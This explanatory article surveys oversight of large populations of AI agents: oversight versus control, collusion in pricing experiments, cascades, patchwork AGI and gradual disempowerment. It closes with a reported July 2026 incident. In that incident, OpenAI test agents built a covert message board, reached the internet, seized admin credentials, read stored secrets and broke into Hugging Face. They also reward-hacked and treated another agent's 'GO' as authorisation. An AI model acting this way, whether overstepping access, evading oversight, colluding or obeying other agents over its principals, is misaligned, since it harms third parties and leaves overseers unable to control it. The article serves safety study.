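# Human oversight of large populations of autonomous AI agents and catastrophic risk

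## Agents, agent economies and what oversight means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human direction at each step. Companies and private users now give agents a growing share of office work, especially programming, and many agents run at the same time. They edit the same files, pass work to one another and, in some places, negotiate and trade for owners who have never met. Human oversight of agent populations aims to keep people informed about this activity and able to stop it when it goes wrong. It is part of AI safety and AI governance, and draws on older work on financial markets, control engineering and company management. The central concern is that large numbers of agents could cause society-wide harm, even if each agent looks safe when its developer tests it alone.

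### Agents and the people behind them

Developers build most current agents around a large language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has no such loop. Software around the model, called the harness, translates its output into actions and the results back into input. It can also make the loop wait for a person's approval. Verbs such as "plans" are shorthand. An agent "plans" when it produces output that would pass for planning in a person, whether or not it understands or intends anything.

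One agent design can run as many copies, called instances. Each instance works from its own context and counts as a separate agent, so a company can go from one agent to a thousand without designing anything new. Because the instances share a design, a flaw in it can show up in all of them at once, whereas an employee's mistake is usually that employee's own.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant agent to book a week's holiday. The assistant asks a second agent to search for flights and a third to compare hotels, then contacts a travel site's booking agent. Another person's assistant is trying to book the same room for the same dates. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two assistants might resolve such a conflict by bargaining. One gives way on some of its principal's preferences,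 and the other pays it in a virtual currency that it can spend on a later task.

Two people have each given one instruction, and five agents have acted on behalf of three principals. The delegation chain is the record of who assigned a task to whom, from the traveller through the assistant to the flight-search agent. The bargain over the room appears in neither traveller's chain, because neither assistant assigned the other a task.

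An agent population consists of many agents that run at the same time and can affect one another, regardless of who owns them. Reid and colleagues define a link between two agents as any channel through which one affects what the other does or knows, so a shared folder is enough, even if the agents never converse. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses a narrower definition of a population, in which it can also try to add members, but the paper's rule of counting active AI systems rather than machines, processes or server requests is useful in general. In an agent economy, agents buy, sell, negotiate and delegate work among themselves. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast agent economy to emerge without anyone planning it, closely mixed with the human economy. An agent economy that people keep wholly or partly separate from the human economy is called a sandbox economy.

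### A company's fleet, a shared market, the open internet

Where agents run mostly determines who can see them and who can stop them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

A company that runs its own fleet of agents sets every agent's objectives and permissions and owns the systems through which they communicate. In principle it can log everything and stop anything, but the agents of different employees may meet in a shared document, calendar or codebase without anyone having arranged it. The supplier of the underlying model sees much less than the company that deploys it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in February 2026 that when customers build their own agents on its models, it has to analyse actions in isolation and cannot reconstruct the longer sequences they belong to.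 Only in Claude Code, its own coding product, can it link requests across sessions and follow a whole workflow. A developer could therefore supply the model for every agent in a fleet without being able to see what the fleet is doing as a whole.

In a market that spans several organisations, participants accept common rules that they negotiate or that a platform sets. Each organisation can inspect and stop its own agents. The platform's operator can monitor what passes through the shared infrastructure and exclude an agent, but that agent keeps running elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues point out that there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system. If a harmful pattern involves agents from four companies, it may be invisible to all four, and stopping it may require several of them to agree.

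On the open internet, agents deal with unknown counterparties and no central body governs them. Whoever started an agent can usually stop it, and a hosting company can cut off the machines it runs on, but nobody can see or halt the whole population. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw add to this population because private users don't need a compliance department's approval. Open-weight models also add to it because anyone with the hardware can download and run them. Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that developers of open-weight chatbots will generally have no oversight of what others deploy.

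An agent's setting depends more on its organisation's choices than on the agent's abilities. The same agent changes setting when its owner connects it to the internet. It can also change setting without anyone deciding it should, if a fault lets it reach the internet.

Most organisations still seem to use the simplest arrangement. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups around mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another. Customer-facing agents mostly did narrow, high-volume jobs under strict limits. Coding tools were the exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. The consultation covered only a selection of firms, and the AI laboratories' own use looks very different.

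### How many agents there are

No one keeps a census of agents, and public lists of them are misleading. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on public blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classed only 0.9% of the registrations as genuine agents. Empty placeholders made up 49.5%, and another 47.0% were templated entries that worked but saw little activity after registration. The number of active agents can also change quickly. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that active agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, peaked near 124,000 a week around the launch and then fell more than tenfold. It also reports that a significant fraction of the registered accounts were inactive or not autonomous.

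Usage records from the companies that run agents are more reliable, but they mostly give shares and growth rates instead of head counts. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week, and the share of individual users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Only about 17% of active ChatGPT and Codex users at outside organisations use Codex, up from just above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), which covers the same research.

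Inside the laboratories, agents already work more hours than people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. By mid-August the company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research teams, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, though this ratio does not show how many agents run at once. Agents also start other agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so a person who launches three agents could be in charge of close to a hundred.

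Agents also have access to more tools than before. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and found about 4,900 in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Tools that can change something outside the agent, rather than only read it, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. Oversight can wait until the work is finished if an agent only reads, but by then it may be too late to undo the harm if the agent has sent, deleted or paid for something.

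The hardware now in production would allow far larger populations. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that computers built with the memory chips projected to ship from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. It counts each continuously running session as one agent. Fewer agents may actually run, because construction delays could keep some of the hardware idle and demand may not grow fast enough to use the rest.

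### Watching and stopping

Oversight means watching and reviewing what agents do, with or without stepping in. Control is the ability to direct, restrict or stop what they do. Many writers treat the two words as synonyms. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how management scholars and AI researchers use them, and warn that legal demands for "human oversight" may write the confusion into law. They take two definitions from the literature on company boards, in which control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight is monitoring others without doing things directly.

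Usage of "oversight" still varies. Manheim and Homewood distinguish it from control partly by timing, with control working before or during operation to prevent a failure and oversight working afterwards or at the level of policy. Reid and colleagues define oversight to include the power to intervene. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) likewise treats the ability to oversee agents and the ability to intervene as a single thing to measure.

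Oversight and control are worth distinguishing because an organisation can have one without the other. A car's electronics control its fuel injection with nobody watching, keeping it within fixed limits at a speed no person could follow. An inquiry after an accident is oversight without control. It may teach other firms something and give managers a reason to be careful, but it cannot prevent the accident it examines. Oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control, since an alarm is useful only to someone who can act on it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that after-the-fact methods cannot by themselves prevent a loss of control over AI systems.

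The usual way to combine the two is a "human in the loop", a person whose approval the system needs before it acts, such as an employee who approves the payments that a company's purchasing agents propose. This approval is meaningful only if the person has enough information, time, competence and authority, and is able to intervene.

The employee needs information that would reveal a bad payment. An amount and a payee's name may not be enough if the problem is how two agents arrived at the price. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing that all oversight requires. Reviewers miss errors because they are fallible or because they do not understand the system. A second review helps only with fallibility, so a company cannot make up for poor understanding by hiring more reviewers.

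Agents most obviously strain the condition that overseers have enough time. Tomašev and colleagues observe that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which often rules out human oversight in real time. Overseers' competence is harder to judge from outside. When a language model changes complex software, even the software's own developers often cannot foresee the effects. Manheim and Homewood think live review of such changes is not meaningful, though automated tests can still catch errors. Boredom and routine also wear down overseers' skills.

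A lack of authority is harder to notice. If the employee is confirming a decision the company has in effect already made, and a refusal would only bring a call from a manager, the approval is a formality. The last condition is that a refusal works, meaning that the payment does not go out or the bank can reverse it before the money is gone. All five conditions must hold at once. An expert who has full authority but only ten seconds per case provides little oversight, and so does one who has a whole day but no way to stop the agent. Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers and deployers to argue, for each risk, that their supervision is sufficient, because having a human in the loop does not show that it is.

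### Why numbers matter

A population of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise links, because each agent can pair with n − 1 others and each link is shared by two agents. Ten agents have 45 possible links, a hundred have 4,950, and 1,200 have 719,400. Doubling a large population roughly quadruples the number of possible links.

A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 1,200 agents would finish in 20 hours. Spending one minute on each possible link between two agents would take 11,990 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Some failures occur only when three agents are involved, and 1,200 agents can form about 287 million groups of three.

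The formula gives the maximum number of links, and real populations can have far fewer. If one agent coordinates the work and the other 1,199 communicate only with it, there are 1,199 links to watch. A folder that every agent can read and write to removes this advantage, because anything one agent leaves there can reach all the others. The designers of a company's fleet can decide how densely its agents connect. In a market, many participants share that decision, and on the open internet nobody makes it. Most links probably carry nothing of interest at any given moment, but an overseer can't be sure in advance which ones will carry something important.

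### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including a permanent loss of human control. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The crash was serious, but it was not a catastrophe in this sense because society recovered. Their example of agents jointly running a laboratory experiment on dangerous pathogens could qualify, since the agents fail to coordinate on safety and the pathogens escape. A permanent loss of control would qualify even if nobody died, because people could no longer correct what happened afterwards.

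Both the crash and the laboratory accident could happen without any agent being malicious or even defective by itself. A population of agents may also have abilities that none of its members has. In the extreme case, called patchwork AGI, general intelligence arises from many narrower agents working together. Tests of single agents can miss both dangers. When the SIPRI essay appeared, individual laboratories still carried out most safety evaluations, and no framework required or enabled them to test how their agents behave with a competitor's.

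## How many agents together can cause a catastrophe

A safety test shows how an agent behaves in an environment the tester chose. In a population, an agent's environment consists largely of other agents, which react to what it does and which the tester has usually never seen. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* why good results for each agent may not carry over to the group. Agents that serve their principals faithfully can still clash because their principals want different things. Errors that would be tolerable in one agent can compound when each agent works from another's output. Abilities that are harmless separately can also become dangerous when agents combine them.

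Developers could test groups instead, but such tests are hard to make realistic. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents that interact with people and with one another, describes existing safety evaluations as often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) calls the question of whether a single model behaves well "the wrong size for this world", in which agents with different owners routinely interact, though he accepts that the question still matters.

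### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Models without this extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31, even though each model's convention works in its own country.

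Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome that agents with different goals could have made better for everyone. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. This is convenient for one diner, but if every assistant did it, nobody could book a table. In GovSim, a benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but more capable agents are also better at taking more than their share. Hammond and colleagues expect general progress in AI to solve miscoordination much more reliably than conflict.

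Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high together. It need not involve any intention, or even any communication.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Researchers have studied collusion more thoroughly than most group failures, probably because markets are easy to simulate and prices are easy to measure. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a technique much simpler than a language model. The program keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every recent price history s and every price a that it could charge next. After charging a price and earning a profit π, it revises one entry:

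new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the resulting price history, and the maximum is the table's highest value for any next price a′ given that history. The learning rate α sets how far new experience overrides old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but occasionally tries one at random. The δ term makes collusion learnable, because a price cut that raises profit today gets a low value if it leads to a history in which the rival charges less too.

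In the basic version, two such programs set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds, across 1,000 separate sessions. They could not communicate, had no instruction to collude and started with no knowledge of the market. Prices typically settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other temporarily charged low prices too, and then both gradually raised them again. Calvano and colleagues call high prices "collusion" only when this kind of punishment sustains them, because programs that have failed to learn how to compete can also set high prices. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

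*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing (2026)* estimates that the algorithms took about a million rounds to learn to collude, which would be more than a century in a market where prices change hourly. It also shows that newer algorithms can learn much faster, though only in some runs.

Language-model agents need no such apprenticeship. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four of them in a simulated market for 200 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They saw the prices of the last 20 rounds but could not communicate, and nobody told them how demand worked. Lee measured the outcome with an index:

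Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a perfect cartel. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Sellers had a strong incentive to undercut each other, since one that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

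Over 20 runs each, markets with four Claude sellers averaged 0.79 and those with four Gemini sellers 0.72. DeepSeek markets averaged 0.24 and GPT markets −0.15. The GPT sellers were not competing, but their average price of 2.62 was higher than a monopolist would choose and drove customers away. Lee used the cheapest model from each company with reasoning at its lowest setting, so larger models may behave differently and the ranking will not last.

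These prices stayed high in a different way than in the earlier experiment. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped reacting. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. This looks more like inertia than punishment, and it might not count as collusion under the stricter definition. Buyers pay too much whether or not it does, and a regulator looking for an agreement or retaliation would find little evidence of either.

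The software around a model can also affect whether agents keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competition should push prices down to roughly the cost of production, and most older learning algorithms ended up close to that level. Language-model agents that set a price every round from the full price history could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received only summaries, and issued a set of probabilities over prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover how a company deploys an agent as well as the agent's model and prompt.

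Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a market in which language models played both buyers and sellers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to one another. Simulated regulatory oversight reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit led sellers to collude sooner and more.

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the German petrol market. Many stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations. Lee adds that margins rose only after both competitors had adopted the software. How far the problem extends to other markets is still disputed, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion (2025)*.

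Although expensive petrol is not a catastrophe, the experiments matter here because the sellers reached an outcome nobody had asked for, without exchanging a message that an overseer could have intercepted. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to expose another's misbehaviour, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these proposals may fail if the two systems cooperate instead.

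### A cascade through critical systems

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make group failures more likely. Network effects and destabilising dynamics are the two that could turn a local fault into a cascade.

How agents are connected affects how errors and malicious content spread among them. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions using the original articles, but fewer than 60% using the eighth rewrites. No single rewrite had to be bad for accuracy to fall this far. Malicious content can also spread through a network. In a simulation of up to a million agents, one harmful input could reach every agent in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough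 to reach a million.

Instability arises when agents keep adapting to one another. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. The 2010 flash crash involved a similar feedback loop that left people little time to respond. Language models can also destabilise one another. In Lee's markets with two GPT sellers and two sellers using another company's model, prices failed to settle in 54 of 60 runs, even though prices usually settled when the other companies' models competed without GPT. The GPT sellers kept moving slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals treated each move as a signal and responded.

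To cause a catastrophe, such a failure would have to reach systems that a society can't function without and do lasting damage. The SIPRI essay says harmful interactions could threaten international security if they occur in government services, critical infrastructure or military operations. Hammond and colleagues describe a military simulation in which language models controlled eight fictional countries. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. Having a person present may not help. During the Iraq war in 2003, American operators had a minute to overrule an automated missile defence system that had targeted a British aircraft. They trusted the system, and both people on board died.

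The separate parts of this route are well supported. Errors have spread between agents in experiments, feedback loops have disrupted real markets, and blackouts have spread through power grids without AI being involved. But we are still inferring that agents will have authority over several critical systems at once, and that a failure will pass from one system to the next faster than people can disconnect them. Companies and governments can still decide how closely to connect those systems.

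### Patchwork AGI

Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" for abilities or goals that a group has but none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to do any task that people routinely do. It argues that a group of agents may reach this level together before any single system does. This "patchwork AGI" would be the extreme case of emergent agency.

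In their worked example, four agents produce a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the coordinator assembles the report. A single good agent can now do all four jobs, so the example is modest.

The argument behind it is economic. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and someone builds software that sends each task to the right one. Common protocols let the agents find one another. If connecting them remains expensive, the network stays sparse and general intelligence comes later. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow denser faster than anyone can build safeguards. A better coordinating program could make the change sudden, though agents might also coordinate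 without one by buying skills from each other. People could also be part of the patchwork, doing physical or expert jobs for agents that set the objectives.

A patchwork AGI might be hard to recognise, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough different kinds of thinking to count as general. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also watch for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Because the change may be gradual, an overseer would need to follow trends as well as thresholds.

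These signs would be difficult to use. Someone has to test each agent in a group separately to show that none could do a task alone, and developers keep replacing the agents. A company can map the traffic within its own fleet, but nobody has such a map for the open internet. The method therefore works best where one owner could stop the agents without it.

A group can also be capable without being an agent. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List says a group counts as an agent if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A corporation can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square doesn't. List also describes a study by Nicholas Miller that created an imaginary student by taking the most common answer to each question on real students' multiple-choice exams. The imaginary student scored much higher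 than the real students' average but had no goals.

A group of agents probably needs more organisation to have a collective goal than to have a collective ability, but the goal may arise without anyone intending it. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that steadily shift users' political views, although each bot only filters content or increases engagement. The researchers would attribute a goal to the group if doing so helps to predict what it does.

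Agents already divide work among themselves, as they do every day in coding tools. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced agents had formed a collective agent, or of any collective agency that posed an obvious risk. Baronchelli has since described a swarm that organised itself inside an evaluation environment, but it had a single owner and fell well short of a general intelligence spread across agents with many owners.

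One of Tomašev and colleagues' premises is also out of date. When they wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but some users now give agents tasks of more than eight hours. The more a single agent can do, the less a patchwork of agents adds, so general intelligence may well appear in one model first. The governance problem would remain, because many copies of that model would be interacting with one another.

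### Competition that rewards the least restrained agents

Even if every developer tried to build careful agents, the careful ones might not stay in use. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the problem with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back with empty holds, while the other ten carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time.

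If boats that ignore warnings earn 10% more each season, and captains copy one another in proportion to earnings, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained boats grows by a factor of 1.1 a season. A fleet that starts out 10% unrestrained would be about evenly split after 23 seasons. Fines that on average exceed the offenders' extra earnings would reverse the trend. Bariach and Law worry that AI agents have no equivalent of a harbourmaster to fine them and no reputation to lose.

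Hammond and colleagues call the general mechanism "selection pressure". It includes training, developers' decisions to replace a model, and customers' choice of one agent over another. Financial trading is a real example, because competition forces firms to use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them, even if nobody wants less supervision.

Experiments suggest that selection does not always reduce cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated game that pits self-interest against the common good, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations began near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. These models are all old. The study also kept each model in a separate population, whereas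 Bariach and Law are concerned with careful and careless agents that meet in the same environment.

Which behaviour competition favours depends on the rules of the market, and the least restrained agent is not always the one that harms the public. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek was the seller most willing to answer a price cut with another, and in two-model markets it earned more than whichever model it competed with. If owners switched to the most profitable seller, DeepSeek would presumably become more common in these markets and prices would fall, which would benefit buyers.

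This route leads to catastrophe only if the restraint that disappears is the kind that prevents serious harm, and penalties on owners are too weak or too slow to restore it. Both conditions are possible, but neither follows from the fishing story. The company that runs an agent usually has a reputation, even if the agent itself may not. The argument is stronger on the open internet, where it may be hard to identify the company.

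### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control through competition, without any agent breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system. Firms and states serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each time an agent fills one of these roles better or more cheaply than a person, an institution needs people a little less. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, firms that employ few people could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

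The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch gave similar accounts earlier. In 2019 Christiano described a world that gets steadily better at achieving measurable goals, such as higher profits or less reported crime, while people lose the ability to tell whether the measures still track what they care about. In 2021 Critch imagined automated companies that trade mainly with one another and gradually use up resources people need to live. Each company does what its market rewards, and none can stop the process alone.

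Large agent populations make this route easier to picture. If one bank uses agents, its customers can still demand to speak to a person, or leave. If the bank, its competitors, its regulator and its customers all rely on agents, the agents do most of the bargaining with each other, and a person who wants to object may no longer understand the arrangements well enough to know where to start. Stopping the agents would also become more disruptive every year, because fewer people would know how to do the work.

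Work is already moving from people to AI, most visibly inside the AI laboratories. That people will lose influence as a result is an inference, and much of the dispute is about whether it is correct. People can delegate work and keep power, as shareholders do when they hire managers, and voting and property rights don't formally depend on who does the work. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that these rights would weaken once institutions no longer needed human cooperation, and there is little direct evidence either way.

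*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This may be hard to reconcile with decaying institutions, because AI development depends on reliable courts, power grids and supply chains. It is less of a problem if the institutions keep working efficiently for someone or something other than the public. This route is the hardest of the four to test because no particular event would mark the point of no return.

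### Do differing agents check one another?

A large population might also be safer than a single powerful system. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Tomašev and colleagues summarise it as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many services with limited tasks than from one all-purpose agent. Drexler also argued that developers can prevent collusion among the services by making them differ in design, training and purpose, and by having some check the work of others. Institutions do something similar when they hire outside auditors.

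The argument depends on the agents failing independently. If 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, about ten fail on a typical day, and the other 990 can notice and compensate. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, no agent fails on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day every agent fails, including the ones that were supposed to check the rest. Testing any single agent would show the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

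Hammond and colleagues expect the real world to look more like the second case. The most advanced models are so expensive to train that a few of them will probably power most agents, and even competing developers use much of the same training data. Shared origins may also help agents cooperate against people's wishes. An agent that meets a copy of itself could reason that the copy will make the same choice, and therefore choose to cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues list shared origins among the advantages agents have over human organisations, because copies of one model are less likely to work against each other.

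Experiments give Drexler's view limited support. Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collusion than sellers running on the same one. In Lee's study, markets with mixed sellers averaged 0.31 on the collusion index and markets with identical sellers averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, higher than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. Only the market with one seller running on a model from each of the four companies was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical sellers. It scored 0.02, and buyers kept about 94% of the benefit of competition over monopoly. However, its prices settled in just 5 of 20 runs, which made them hard to predict.

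## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a channel for exchanging messages. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were behind the intrusion until a week after it ended. The incident is the best-documented failure so far to oversee a large population of agents.

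On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that reconstructed the breach and its own response. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. They investigated on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the intrusion.

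Many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered some of the agents involved, to do most of the reading. The investigators found that it made mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their message counts are therefore more reliable than their findings about why agents acted as they did.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

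OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers, many of them without internet access. Agents installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and many agents shared. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

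Around the same time, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board and other agents going online where the rules forbade it. This was nearly eight weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to step in. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. The staff who investigated traced it to a cybersecurity test and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not explain that advice in its report.

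Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an Artifactory outage. On 5 July, security staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running on 6 July. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents were back on the internet and had started a new board.

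The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and used material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging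 Face credentials among the agents' files and connected its agents to the intrusion. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI attributes the missed warnings mostly to organisational problems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May. OpenAI's technical report adds that misbehaving agents do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that the company is now specifying who must respond and who may stop a run. OpenAI was still reviewing the failure in late August.

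*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, takes a harsher view, describing several occasions on which staff saw the message board and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell their superiors. The events of 27 June fit this reading, since somebody considered stopping the test and advised against it. OpenAI has published too little about May to show whether the team made a similar decision or didn't see the significance of what it had found.

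The July repair also fixed only part of the problem. Staff closed the security holes they had found, but agents had not needed a security hole to build the original message board. They had used credentials that OpenAI gave them for installing software. The model that drove the intrusion had been trained while the board was in use, so erasing the messages did not remove whatever it had learned from them.

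### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

In ExploitGym, the test behind the intrusion, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, though a task that nobody has solved may still be solvable.

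The instructions do not seem to have been at fault. Wijk and colleagues report that agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report.

Agents rarely gave up on a task. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. Some training tasks had accidentally been impossible to complete with the tools provided, and agents that completed them by going beyond those tools were still rewarded. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers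 didn't intend. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during one of the model's training runs. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as frequent throughout that run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Once agents could communicate, they also took on goals from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The approval traced back to an agent that had no right to give it. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with.

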